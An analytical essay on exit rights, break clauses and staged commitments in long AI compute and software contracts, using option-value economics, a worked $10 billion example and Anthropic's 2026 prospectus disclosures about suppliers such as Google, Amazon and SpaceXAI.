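# Exit rights and staged terms in large AI contracts signed before the safety evidence exists

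## Why AI commitments come before the safety evidence

An exit right is a contract term that lets a party end, shrink or change a deal before it expires. Staged terms split a large commitment into parts, and each new part starts only when the buyer approves it or someone reaches a stated milestone. These terms matter in artificial intelligence because developers, cloud companies and governments now sign contracts that run for five, ten or nearly twenty years, while safety evidence emerges gradually over the same years. This evidence includes test results, incidents and field experience that show how dangerous or reliable an AI system is.

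A company can commit to long-term spending on computing while its chief executive calls for slower AI progress. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called for slower improvement in what AI models can do. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with much of the spending stretching to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). These positions are compatible because a company can hold many machines and still train new models slowly, but Anthropic will owe much of the money however fast it trains them.

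### What buyers commit to

Three kinds of commitment are at issue: computing power, AI software, and deployment in services that people rely on.

Computing power, or compute, means time on the specialised data-centre chips that train and run AI models. AI developers are the big buyers and cloud companies the main sellers. In late October 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet together had a backlog of nearly $1.7 trillion in signed but undelivered business, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026). Not all of that business is AI. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm cited in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), puts AI-specific services at around a third of the present cloud market, though the mix in contracts for future years may well be different.

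Companies and public bodies also buy the software, either as direct access to a model or as a product with a model inside it. Anthropic, one of the sellers, had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's account of the same filing. That figure measures purchases more than commitments, because it combines long contracts with use that a customer can drop next month.

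Deployment is harder to see in financial accounts. Once a benefits office or hospital starts using a system, it arranges its staff, forms and deadlines around it, and much of that commitment never appears in a contract. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). They had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). The doubling probably overstates the real growth. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution whether better reporting or new uses explained the rise, she said it was "probably both and also NASA", because NASA's list had grown sharply.

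### Why the signature comes first

A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, takes 24 to 36 months to build, according to *The AI Boom’s Hidden Payment Schedule* in the newsletter Gradient Flow. A developer that wants one in 2029 has to sign in 2026 or 2027. Signing early feels cheaper than it is because payments generally start only when the capacity arrives, so much of the cash cost of contracts from 2025 and 2026 falls in 2027 and 2028.

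Somebody has to pay for the chips and buildings in the meantime, and lenders want to know where their repayments will come from. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes one such deal. Anthropic committed to lease more than a gigawatt of systems built on TPUs, Google's AI chips, for five years. Relying on that promise, investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company set up to buy the racks and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the hardware, backs $30 billion of the total, which lowered the interest rate.

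An early exit by Anthropic would cut off the money that repays the loan. The lenders could try to lease the machines to someone else, but Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers that riskier for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use TPUs (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, relaying reporting by Fortune). Lenders therefore have good reason to charge for an exit right or refuse one.

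Waiting to buy computing capacity can cost an AI developer more. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at significantly higher cost than under its long-term agreements. That premium reflects a shortage, and in a glut a buyer who waited would pay less. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) describes two risks: the company loses sales if the chips come late, and it pays for idle computers if they come on time but demand falls short. Safety testing adds a third risk, because a result may give the developer a reason not to run the model even when the computers are ready and customers are waiting.

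Software buyers sign early because sellers make it cheap to start. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that federal agencies have relied heavily on trial periods and discounted prices from AI companies, according to Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit body. A discount that expires gives agencies a reason to adopt a product before they evaluate it.

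### When the evidence arrives

Nobody can test a new AI model until training, the long computation that sets its internal numbers, has produced something to test. Engineers can extrapolate from earlier models, which gives some evidence, but a new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. Once the model exists, testers can check whether it will help with dangerous tasks, whether users can trick it out of its restrictions, and how it behaves when it has tools and little supervision. These results can arrive before the model's release, but they arrive long after the developer has signed the contract for the computers.

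Other safety evidence can come only from use. Suppose each request to a system has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious failure. A test of 10,000 requests would have about a 1% chance of catching one, while a service handling a million requests a day would average about one a day. Use also exposes problems that tests can only imitate, such as users misunderstanding the answers or staff no longer checking them.

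Someone has to collect this evidence. Agencies marked 445 of the 3,611 federal uses as high-impact, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally by AI Analytics. Agencies must test high-impact systems, assess their effects on people's rights, obtain an independent review, monitor them and offer an appeal. For each of these safeguards, roughly seven in ten of the agencies in the tally reported nothing. The inventory holds only what agencies chose to report, so a blank entry does not prove that an agency skipped the work. Still, an agency that does not monitor a system is unlikely to find the reason it would need to leave the contract.

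The gap is wider for compute. A site that opens in 2029 with five-year equipment leases will be running models in 2034 that nobody has designed yet. A buyer who signs today therefore cannot close the gap with more testing.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described this bind in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but no one could have foreseen the smog or the leaded petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, decades later, the system built around cars had become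 very hard to change.

Collingridge argued that technologies get harder to control because they come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, puts more weight on people: groups with an interest in a technology's continuance gather around it and obstruct control. In the TPU deal, the lenders and the chip supplier have such an interest before Anthropic has trained anything on the new machines. A long contract can therefore make control difficult from the day it is signed, rather than only late in a technology's development.

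Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo at little expense. He also suggested keeping options open, and Genus and Stirling explain that many small units make it easier to change course than a few very large ones that need specialised and costly infrastructure. Buyers who commit to gigawatt data centres go strongly against that advice.

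Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. The philosopher Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, used this admission to criticize his advice to stay flexible. If nobody can predict a new technology's effects, nobody can estimate what it will cost to watch for errors and fix them, or whether the errors will be bad enough to justify the expense. The advice is then no help in deciding how much flexibility to buy. Croy added that when a problem is urgent, a less flexible course may be more reasonable.

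The objection seems right about technologies in general but only half right about contracts. A supplier can quote one price for a ten-year term and another for a term that the buyer may leave after three, so the buyer can find out what flexibility costs. The buyer still has to guess the benefit, which depends on how likely a bad finding is and how much it would matter to be able to act on it. Croy's own remedy helps a little. He held that prediction comes in degrees (people in 1990 could foresee far more about the electric car than people in 1908 could about the car) and that some but not all of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct. A developer with a dozen compute contracts could apply the same rule by keeping part of its capacity on terms that it can leave.

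### Stopping the payments, the system or the dependence

To "reverse" a commitment can mean to stop paying, stop running the system, or stop depending on it. People often use the word as if all three always happened together.

A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. According to Mint's *Explained*, Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036 and must pay any shortfall. If tests in 2028 showed that one of its models was dangerous, Anthropic could switch the machines off immediately but would still owe the money.

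Take-or-pay contracts can still do harm even though they let the buyer switch the AI off, which is what matters most for safety. An idle month costs as much as a busy one, so the buyer always has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence favorably and start again. Easing the buyer's financial strain also doesn't always reduce how much AI runs. Gradient Flow lists three options for a take-or-pay customer under strain: raise more capital, renegotiate, or sublease the capacity. A sublease eases the budget but gives another company use of the machines, and that company's models may be no safer.

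A buyer can end a contract and stop paying the supplier but still depend on the service. From January to September 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security ended 438 contracts under termination for convenience, a government buyer's right to end a contract without showing that the supplier is at fault. GAO found that the department had since committed more than $1.7 billion through other contracts to meet the same information-technology needs, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO* (2026). The department ended the contracts to save money, and they were not for AI in particular.

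### The terms of a contract that a buyer can leave

A non-cancellable commitment is one that the buyer cannot end early unless the supplier seriously breaches the contract. It often comes with a take-or-pay term, which fixes what the buyer owes while the contract is in force.

A break point is a date or event at which a party may end the contract early on stated terms, and a break fee is what that party pays to do so. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has simple break points. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Because the right is mutual, it lets the buyer give up capacity it doesn't want but also lets the supplier withdraw capacity the buyer needs.

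In a staged commitment, each part starts only after a new decision or a stated milestone. According to Mint, Amazon's financing for Anthropic comes in portions of $5 billion, up to $15 billion in total, and each portion depends on Anthropic meeting a milestone for computing capacity. The finding or event that brings a term into force is its trigger, which here is the capacity milestone. The parties to an AI contract could choose a safety test as the trigger instead, and the staging would work the same way.

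An upgrade option gives the buyer the right to swap its order for a newer or safer version under the same contract. With AI software, this may be worth more than a right to leave, because a buyer who learns of a flaw in one model often still wants a model. The option protects the buyer only if a better version exists when the flaw is discovered, and it does not help a buyer who concludes that using AI for that purpose was a mistake.

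A party is locked in when leaving costs so much that it stays even though it would not sign again, and lock-in comes in degrees. If the federal agencies whose discounts are running out were firmly locked in, they would pay the full price and carry on. Thomas instead expects their use of AI to slow over the next eight to ten months, which suggests that many of them can still cut back. When a service depends on one system, the remedy is an exit plan, meaning the steps, data transfers and replacement prepared in advance to make leaving possible. Without one, an agency may have the right to end a contract but no way to keep the service running.

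## What the right to stop is worth

A supplier that grants an exit right will usually want something in return, such as a higher price or a break fee. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how much a buyer should be willing to pay for such a right. They began by asking whether a government should clear a forest before anyone knew what the forest was worth. Their answer also applies to AI contracts, but it depends on conditions that some of those contracts don't meet.

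### Irreversible decisions

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work, found the same flaw in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An analyst normally recommends a project if its net present value, the expected benefits minus the expected costs, is above zero. This treats the choice as now or never. But a planner who can't restore a forest after clearing it can leave it alone this year and decide next year, when more is known. The analyst has missed the value of keeping that option. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) describes Henry's version as the claim that a rational person who expects to learn more before choosing again will take a less irreversible position today.

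The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could become farmland. The planner knows what the crops would earn but not whether the forest holds valuable genetic information, and can find out by waiting one period. After the wait, clearing the forest brings 140 either way, and preserving it brings 320 if the information is there and 60 if it is not. A planner who waits therefore gets 320 or 140, while one who promised at the start to preserve the forest forever gets 320 or 60. With the chapter's odds, waiting also beats clearing the forest at once.

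Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, which is the right to buy something at a set price without having to. Building the factory uses up the option, so Dixit and Pindyck counted the option's lost value as one of the factory's costs. A factory that is only expected to break even is therefore not worth building yet.

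Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact condition for committing now. It has three parts:

- NPV, the net present value, is what the project is worth if the buyer must choose between now and never.
- SOV, the simple option value, is what a buyer who holds off gains from being able to go ahead later, even without learning anything.
- QOV, the quasi-option value, is what the buyer gains on top of that by learning something before the later decision.

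Committing now is strictly better only if NPV > QOV + SOV. A positive net present value is not enough.

Dixit and Pindyck measured option value slightly differently, as the best the buyer can do when waiting is possible minus the best it can do when the choice is now or never. This difference is zero whenever the buyer should commit at once. The quasi-option value can still be positive in that case, because learning would help a buyer who waited even if waiting is a mistake.

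The extra value disappears if the buyer can undo the step for free or will learn nothing before the later decision. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is usually a matter of degree. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. A contract makes the buyer's own irreversible cost easier to measure, since it is what the buyer has spent plus what it still owes after leaving, but no contract puts a similar figure on harm to other people.

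The theory also has limits. Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied all-or-nothing choices, and economists have argued about what happens when the buyer can choose how much to commit. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for flexibility holds more widely than most people had recognized, but it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The all-or-nothing model is probably close enough for a company deciding whether to sign one large contract.

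Some evidence suggests that people act on this reasoning. Subjects in Rauchs and Willinger's experiment chose much as Henry's result predicts. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that option theory explained when Canadian copper mines added capacity and how much they added, and it rejected the plain net-present-value rule. But mine owners have long records of copper prices, and nobody has a comparable record for AI safety findings.

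Estimates of option value vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. It also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. Their answers implied that, to decide now instead of after another year of learning, they would want compensation of more than 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up.

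### A $10 billion example

This example uses invented numbers. An AI developer is considering a computing project that costs $10 billion. There is an 80% chance that later safety evidence will be good and the project will be worth $13 billion. There is a 20% chance that the evidence will be bad, in which case the developer cannot sell what it planned to and the project is worth nothing.

If the contract cannot be cancelled, the expected value is 0.8 × 13 − 10 = $0.4 billion. If the developer can instead leave after spending $3 billion by paying a $1 billion break fee, it loses $4 billion rather than $10 billion if the evidence is bad. The expected value is then 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = $1.6 billion. The right to leave is worth the difference, $1.2 billion.

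A quicker calculation gives the same figure. The right changes nothing when the evidence is good, so its value is the chance of bad evidence times the money saved by leaving. Here that chance is 0.2, and leaving saves the developer $7 billion in further payments minus a $1 billion break fee, so the right is worth 0.2 × (7 − 1) = $1.2 billion. Each extra $1 billion on the fee reduces that value by $0.2 billion, until it reaches zero at a fee of $7 billion.

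This partly answers Croy's complaint that nobody can decide how much flexibility to buy without predicting a technology's effects. If the supplier asks $300 million for the break, the developer should accept if it thinks the chance of bad evidence is above 5%, because 5% of $6 billion is $300 million. The developer only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 5%, not make a forecast.

The developer could also sign nothing until the evidence is in. If delay is free and the evidence arrives anyway, it avoids every loss:

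| Choice | Good evidence (80%) | Bad evidence (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cancellable contract | +$3bn | −$10bn | $0.4bn |
| Contract with the break | +$3bn | −$4bn | $1.6bn |
| Wait, then sign if the evidence is good | +$3bn | $0 | $2.4bn |

In Traeger's terms, the project's net present value is $0.4 billion. Being able to sign later without new information is also worth $0.4 billion, and learning first adds $2 billion, for a total of $2.4 billion. Since this total exceeds the project's net present value, the developer should not make a non-cancellable commitment now.

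The break also changes which projects go ahead. With a non-cancellable contract, a developer needs to be at least 77% confident of good evidence before the project pays, but with the break it needs only 57%. *Pessimism, disinvestment and NPV* makes the same point more generally: the option to close a project can account for much of its value, and can justify projects that would otherwise look too risky. An exit right therefore benefits the developer but does not automatically improve safety. It encourages companies to start projects that are more likely to turn out badly, which is safe only if they actually stop when the evidence is bad.

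The developer may not use the break when it should. A manager who argued for the project may not want to admit that it failed, or staff may depend on a system that has no replacement ready. Buyers do leave such rights unused, as with the break clause in the NHS data platform contract, though this is not always a mistake. If the developer uses the break in only half the cases where it should, the right is worth 0.5 × 1.2 = $0.6 billion.

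Timing matters even more, because the right is worth nothing if the evidence comes after the break date. On that date the developer knows only the original odds. Continuing costs another $7 billion and brings an expected $10.4 billion, so the developer continues. If unfavorable evidence arrives later, the right has already expired. This is a serious weakness in compute contracts, which can outlast several generations of models.

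The example also overstates the quality of the evidence, because real safety tests sometimes raise false alarms. A developer that leaves a good project by mistake gives up a $3 billion profit and takes a $4 billion loss. If the tests catch every bad project but also fail more than about 21% of good ones, a developer that follows them does worse than one with no right to leave. In that case it should ignore the tests, and the right is again worth nothing. Better tests and exit rights therefore make each other more valuable, and a buyer who pays for only one may be wasting its money.

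### Why buyers commit anyway

Waiting looks best in the table because the table assumes that evidence arrives whatever the developer does, which is often untrue. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier uses the release of genetically modified crops to study the case where only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and shows that the argument for holding back can then fail. The same problem arises with AI failures that appear only when a system is in use.

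In the example, a developer that waits and learns nothing gets at most $0.4 billion, the value of signing blind later, while the contract with the break still gives it $1.6 billion. Charlier's argument is therefore strong against waiting but weak against starting small, unless a small start would reveal nothing useful, for instance because a danger appears only at full scale.

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI companies as mixing small and large steps in this way. In the model, a company privately observes the technical state of its product, which drifts up and down. It can make a cheap, reversible "patch", such as a price change or a small round of extra training, or a costly, less reversible "pivot", such as a new base model. The best policy is to patch when the state falls to a lower threshold, pivot when it rises to an upper one, and otherwise leave the product alone. Customers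 judge the product's quality from the performance and safety results the company publishes, and adopt it once their belief about its quality passes a separate threshold.

The company also controls how often it publishes those results, and Buhai's model predicts that it will stop publishing just before a major release. This prediction is theoretical and still needs testing against real release records. If the prediction is right, a buyer whose break date falls during such a pause must decide using old evidence just as the product is about to change most. Customers in the model can at least see that the company has stopped publishing, and they know that the pause itself carries no information. Real customers usually get no such notice, so a break clause is worth more if the contract also obliges the supplier to hand over its latest test results before the break date.

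Suppliers have a more direct objection: they take on the risk that the buyer sheds. A company that builds a data centre for one customer makes an irreversible investment of its own. Pindyck (1990) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that such investment is especially sensitive to risk, including risk to future cash flows. A supplier whose customer can leave easily will build less or charge more.

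The strength of this objection depends on how much the supplier can save when the buyer leaves. If it has not yet spent the remaining $7 billion, or can lease the machines to someone else for as much, the exit costs it little and the two sides can find a price that suits both. If it has spent everything and nobody else wants the machines, it loses $6 billion when the buyer leaves. That is an expected loss of $1.2 billion, exactly what the right is worth to the buyer. The right then only moves the loss from one company to the other, and a sensible supplier will charge at least $1.2 billion for it. The TPUs that Anthropic is leasing are closer to this second case than Nvidia's chips would be.

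The practical answer is to time break dates to the supplier's spending, since a break is much cheaper to grant just before the builder pours concrete for the next hall than just after. Debt makes this more important. In Buhai's model, borrowing does not affect when a company makes easily reversible changes. It can distort less reversible ones, but by no more than it would cost to switch course if the lenders took over. Splitting a large step into reversible parts therefore limits the damage debt can do.

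Delay has drawbacks too. *Adding important nuances* notes that waiting often reduces a project's benefits gradually and sometimes means losing the opportunity entirely. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate change, where a government that delays avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Governments that placed at-risk vaccine orders before trial results were also concerned about losing time.

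In the example, a good project that starts on time is worth $13 billion. If a late start cuts that value by more than $1 billion, signing the contract with the break is better than waiting. If it cuts the value by more than $2.5 billion, even the non-cancellable contract is better than waiting. A shortage of computing power could easily cost a developer that much, so it is hard to fault AI companies simply for signing early. But the contract with the break lets the developer start on the same day, so avoiding delay doesn't justify giving up the break, though it may justify paying for one.

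### Harm that the buyer does not pay for

So far the developer has borne all the losses. Now suppose that running the system after bad evidence would do $20 billion of harm to other people. A developer with a non-cancellable contract saves nothing by stopping, so assume it carries on, while one with the break saves $6 billion by leaving, so it leaves. The right is now worth 0.2 × (6 + 20) = $5.2 billion to society but still only $1.2 billion to the developer.

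The developer will pay too little for the right to stop. If the supplier needs $2 billion to cover the cost of granting it, the developer will refuse, although the deal would make society better off overall. The project may then go ahead without that right because it is still worth $0.4 billion to the developer, even though it is worth −$3.6 billion to society once the 20% chance of $20 billion in harm is included. A break fee close to $7 billion protects the supplier well but leaves the developer with almost no financial reason to stop a dangerous system.

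The $5.2 billion figure assumes that leaving saves real resources and, more importantly, that a developer without the right would keep running the system. If the supplier has already spent the money and cannot reuse the machines, the $6 billion only changes hands, and the social value of the right is 0.2 × 20 = $4 billion. If the developer would switch the system off anyway, out of conscience or fear for its reputation, it prevents the harm without an exit right, and the right is worth no more to society than to the developer. The same is true if the law makes the developer pay for the harm. Liability and exit rights are therefore partly substitutes, and exit rights matter most where victims would struggle to sue.

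Government is the obvious candidate to pay for the extra $4 billion of value. It could require break clauses, pay for them or insist on them in its own purchases. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue more broadly that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and spend heavily on being ready to regulate later. They recommend reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models and more expert staff. They also favor rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs, which is close to how a staged contract works. Their economic reason for involving government, given in a preview version of the essay, is that competition pushes companies to invest too little in safety and markets handle risks to national security or democracy badly.

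Winter and Bullock argue that if AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth its cost. That seems reasonable for the measures they list, which cost taxpayers money but barely slow companies down. The argument is harder to apply to contracts, because an exit right can raise the price of computing power or stop a data centre from being built, which is the kind of harm to innovation they want to avoid. A government that wanted break clauses in every large compute contract would still need to calculate whether the benefits outweigh that harm.

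They also answer the worry that a government with more power to act will act too soon. They reply that elected bodies should supervise the regulators, and that most of their proposals give government information rather than power. Exit rights raise the same worry more strongly, because a buyer with a broad right to leave can use it for reasons unrelated to safety, as the Department of Homeland Security did to save money. Tying the right to a safety trigger would prevent this, but the two sides would then have to agree in advance on what counts as a bad finding.

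The last objection is that if a developer pauses while its competitors continue, it may lose its customers and prevent no harm, because someone else will run a system just as dangerous. Winter and Bullock similarly doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make catastrophe less likely in the long run, since they think research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states.

This objection is sometimes right as an argument against waiting to sign. It is weaker against a break clause, because a developer with one starts as early as its rivals and stops only if it finds a problem. If there is an even chance that a rival would do the same $20 billion of harm anyway, the right's value to society falls from $5.2 billion to 0.2 × (6 + 10) = $3.2 billion, which is still well above what the developer would pay. The developer can also influence those odds. If it publishes the finding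 that made it stop, rivals with similar systems may find the same fault, and some may stop too.

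## Anthropic's compute contracts

Anthropic has bought computing power from at least eight suppliers on very different exit terms, so its contracts show what a single buyer could get from each. The terms became public in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October to sell shares. Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 and 10 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

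Tom's Hardware went through the October version supplier by supplier. In the table, "serious breach" means a breach that the supplier fails to fix.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | About $161.2bn | Five years per lease | Only on a default |
| Google | At least $114.5bn | July 2033 | Serious breach |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | April 2036 | Serious breach |
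| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | May 2033 | Serious breach, or for portions not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after lock-ins that end in January and March 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | 2033 | Missed delivery or availability targets, or serious breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | 2034 | $34.9bn of it if Lambda does not secure its building lease in time; otherwise missed delivery milestones or serious breach |
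| AMD | Expected to exceed $20bn | Not stated | Serious breach |

None of these exits depends on a safety finding. If one of Anthropic's models fails a dangerous-capability test, Google has not breached anything.

The terms roughly fit the idea that a supplier will grant an exit for little in return if it can rent the machines to someone else. SpaceXAI's Colossus data centre was reportedly using less than half its capacity in 2025, before Anthropic arrived, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. Its Nvidia chips suit many customers, whereas Broadcom, which allows no exit, supplies TPUs that suit few. Microsoft is an exception because it also supplies Nvidia chips but holds Anthropic to the full term, so bargaining power probably matters too.

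### Contracts that Anthropic must pay in full

The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft total at least $269.4 billion. Google and Amazon can each charge Anthropic for any shortfall below the minimum, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story about an earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus.

Suppose Anthropic learned something at the end of April 2027 that made it want to stop using all three suppliers. If the minimums are spread evenly over each term, it would still owe about $238 billion, with $97.6 billion going to Google, $99 billion to Amazon and $41.5 billion to Microsoft. The real sum would probably be larger, because payments tend to rise as suppliers deliver more capacity.

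In most cases, the minimums would not be a serious obstacle to safety. Anthropic is buying time on machines, which it treats as one pool for all its work, so if it withdrew one model, it could use the same machines for an older or safer one. The minimums become a serious obstacle only when a finding covers every model Anthropic might run, or when so many customers leave that it has no useful work for the capacity.

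Anthropic can delay some payments to Broadcom but still owes them. Under a March 2026 deal, it may cover lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion in interest a year. A safety pause that cut revenue enough to miss those conditions would therefore also raise the interest Anthropic owes.

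Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, alongside shareholders' financial interests. This gives them some legal protection if they make an expensive safety decision, but it doesn't reduce what Anthropic has to pay Google.

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It then signed about $245 billion of new minimums, including leases. Anthropic explained to investors that compute supply would be the main limit on AI development. If that is right, a buyer who held out for exit rights might have got less compute.

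### From a 180-day lease to a lock-in until 2027

The SpaceXAI agreements are much easier to leave, but leaving became harder during 2026. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It gave no price, length or exit terms. Two weeks later SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, filed a prospectus for a share sale. According to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party may leave on 90 days' notice. News coverage led with the full amount, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

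On 28 May Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had not committed to a multi-year lease of Colossus. He called the deal a 180-day lease that either side could then end with 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* concluded that the supposed $45 billion contract was a six-month rental.

SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, gave different terms. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the two companies' filings, either side could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months. That commits Anthropic for about six months, whereas Musk's version, taken literally, commits it for 180 days plus 90, or about nine months. Musk may have counted the notice period within his 180 days. The prospectus is the better guide, since a company can be sued over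 errors in one. Under its terms, Anthropic's unavoidable commitment was at most six months at $1.25 billion a month, or $7.5 billion.

SpaceX also cited the exit clause as a reason not to publish its agreements with Anthropic. A US company must publish a contract made in the ordinary course of business if its business substantially depends on that contract. When SEC staff asked about the Anthropic agreements, SpaceX replied that it did not depend on them, and so did not have to file them, because it could easily find other customers and either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences". By the third quarter, one unnamed customer was bringing in 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, and Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. A right to leave can thus help a company keep a contract private, which makes it harder for outsiders to check for safety terms.

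By September, Anthropic's draft prospectus listed maximum spending of $84.5 billion. In October the maximum was $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. The notice period remained 90 days, but the earliest date for giving notice moved from about August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. The amendment of 10 November kept these terms, according to Infobae.

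One plausible reason for the longer lock-in is that it guarantees SpaceX rent on new machines. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in October that new deployments were earning back their cost in less than a year at current prices. At that rate, several months of guaranteed payments cover much of the cost, so SpaceX can afford to let the customer leave afterwards. Lenders who expect five years of lease payments can't afford to let a customer leave that early.

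### Leaving on the first possible day

The table gives the price of the earliest exit as a range because the quoted terms state only the months in which the lock-ins end and don't divide the $3.1 billion between the two agreements. The range counts everything Anthropic would owe from 1 December 2026 at the full monthly rate.

| | Lock-ins end on the first of the month | Lock-ins end on the last of the month |
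|---|---|---|
| The January agreement stops | About 1 April 2027 | About 1 May 2027 |
| The March agreement stops | About 30 May 2027 | About 29 June 2027 |
| Owed if nearly all the fee is in the January agreement | $12.4bn | $15.5bn |
| Owed if the fee splits equally | $15.5bn | $18.6bn |
| Owed if nearly all the fee is in the March agreement | $18.6bn | $21.7bn |

If the January agreement costs *f* billion dollars a month, the left-hand column is 4*f* + 6(3.1 − *f*), because Anthropic pays for four months of that agreement and six of the other. The right-hand column adds a month of each. This one-month difference also explains why published exit dates differ. Cape Fear Advisors gives early April and the end of May, which fits lock-ins that end on the first day of the month. Infobae gives late April and late June, which fits lock-ins that end on the last day.

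About $9.2 billion of the bill covers the notice periods, however the fee is divided. The quoted terms include no break fee, so the cost of leaving is what Anthropic pays for those 90 days. It could keep using the machines during that time unless it was leaving because it had nothing safe to run on them.

Leaving at the first opportunity would save Anthropic far more. If the $120.5 billion ceiling includes payments made before December, the saving would be roughly $85 billion to $100 billion. Those payments will probably total between $8 billion and $14 billion, judging by the June price and SpaceX's third-quarter revenue from the unnamed customer.

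In the earlier $10 billion example, the developer had a single break date and could not use evidence that arrived after it. Anthropic can exercise its right to leave the SpaceXAI agreements at any time from early 2027 until they expire. If it makes an alarming discovery in 2028, it can still leave at a cost of about $9.2 billion. Leaving over a discovery in December 2026 would cost more, because neither lock-in will have ended.

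It is unclear whether Anthropic pays extra for this freedom. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at a premium, but it disclosed neither the supplier nor the size of the premium. If the premium were 25%, $1 billion of that $5 billion would be the extra cost of buying late and for a short term. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that total compute costs rose from 48 cents to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the same quarter.

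### The supplier can leave too

SpaceX has the same right to give notice. Anthropic will want to use it when computing power is cheap or demand for its models is weak, while SpaceX will want to use it when computing power is scarce and another customer would pay more.

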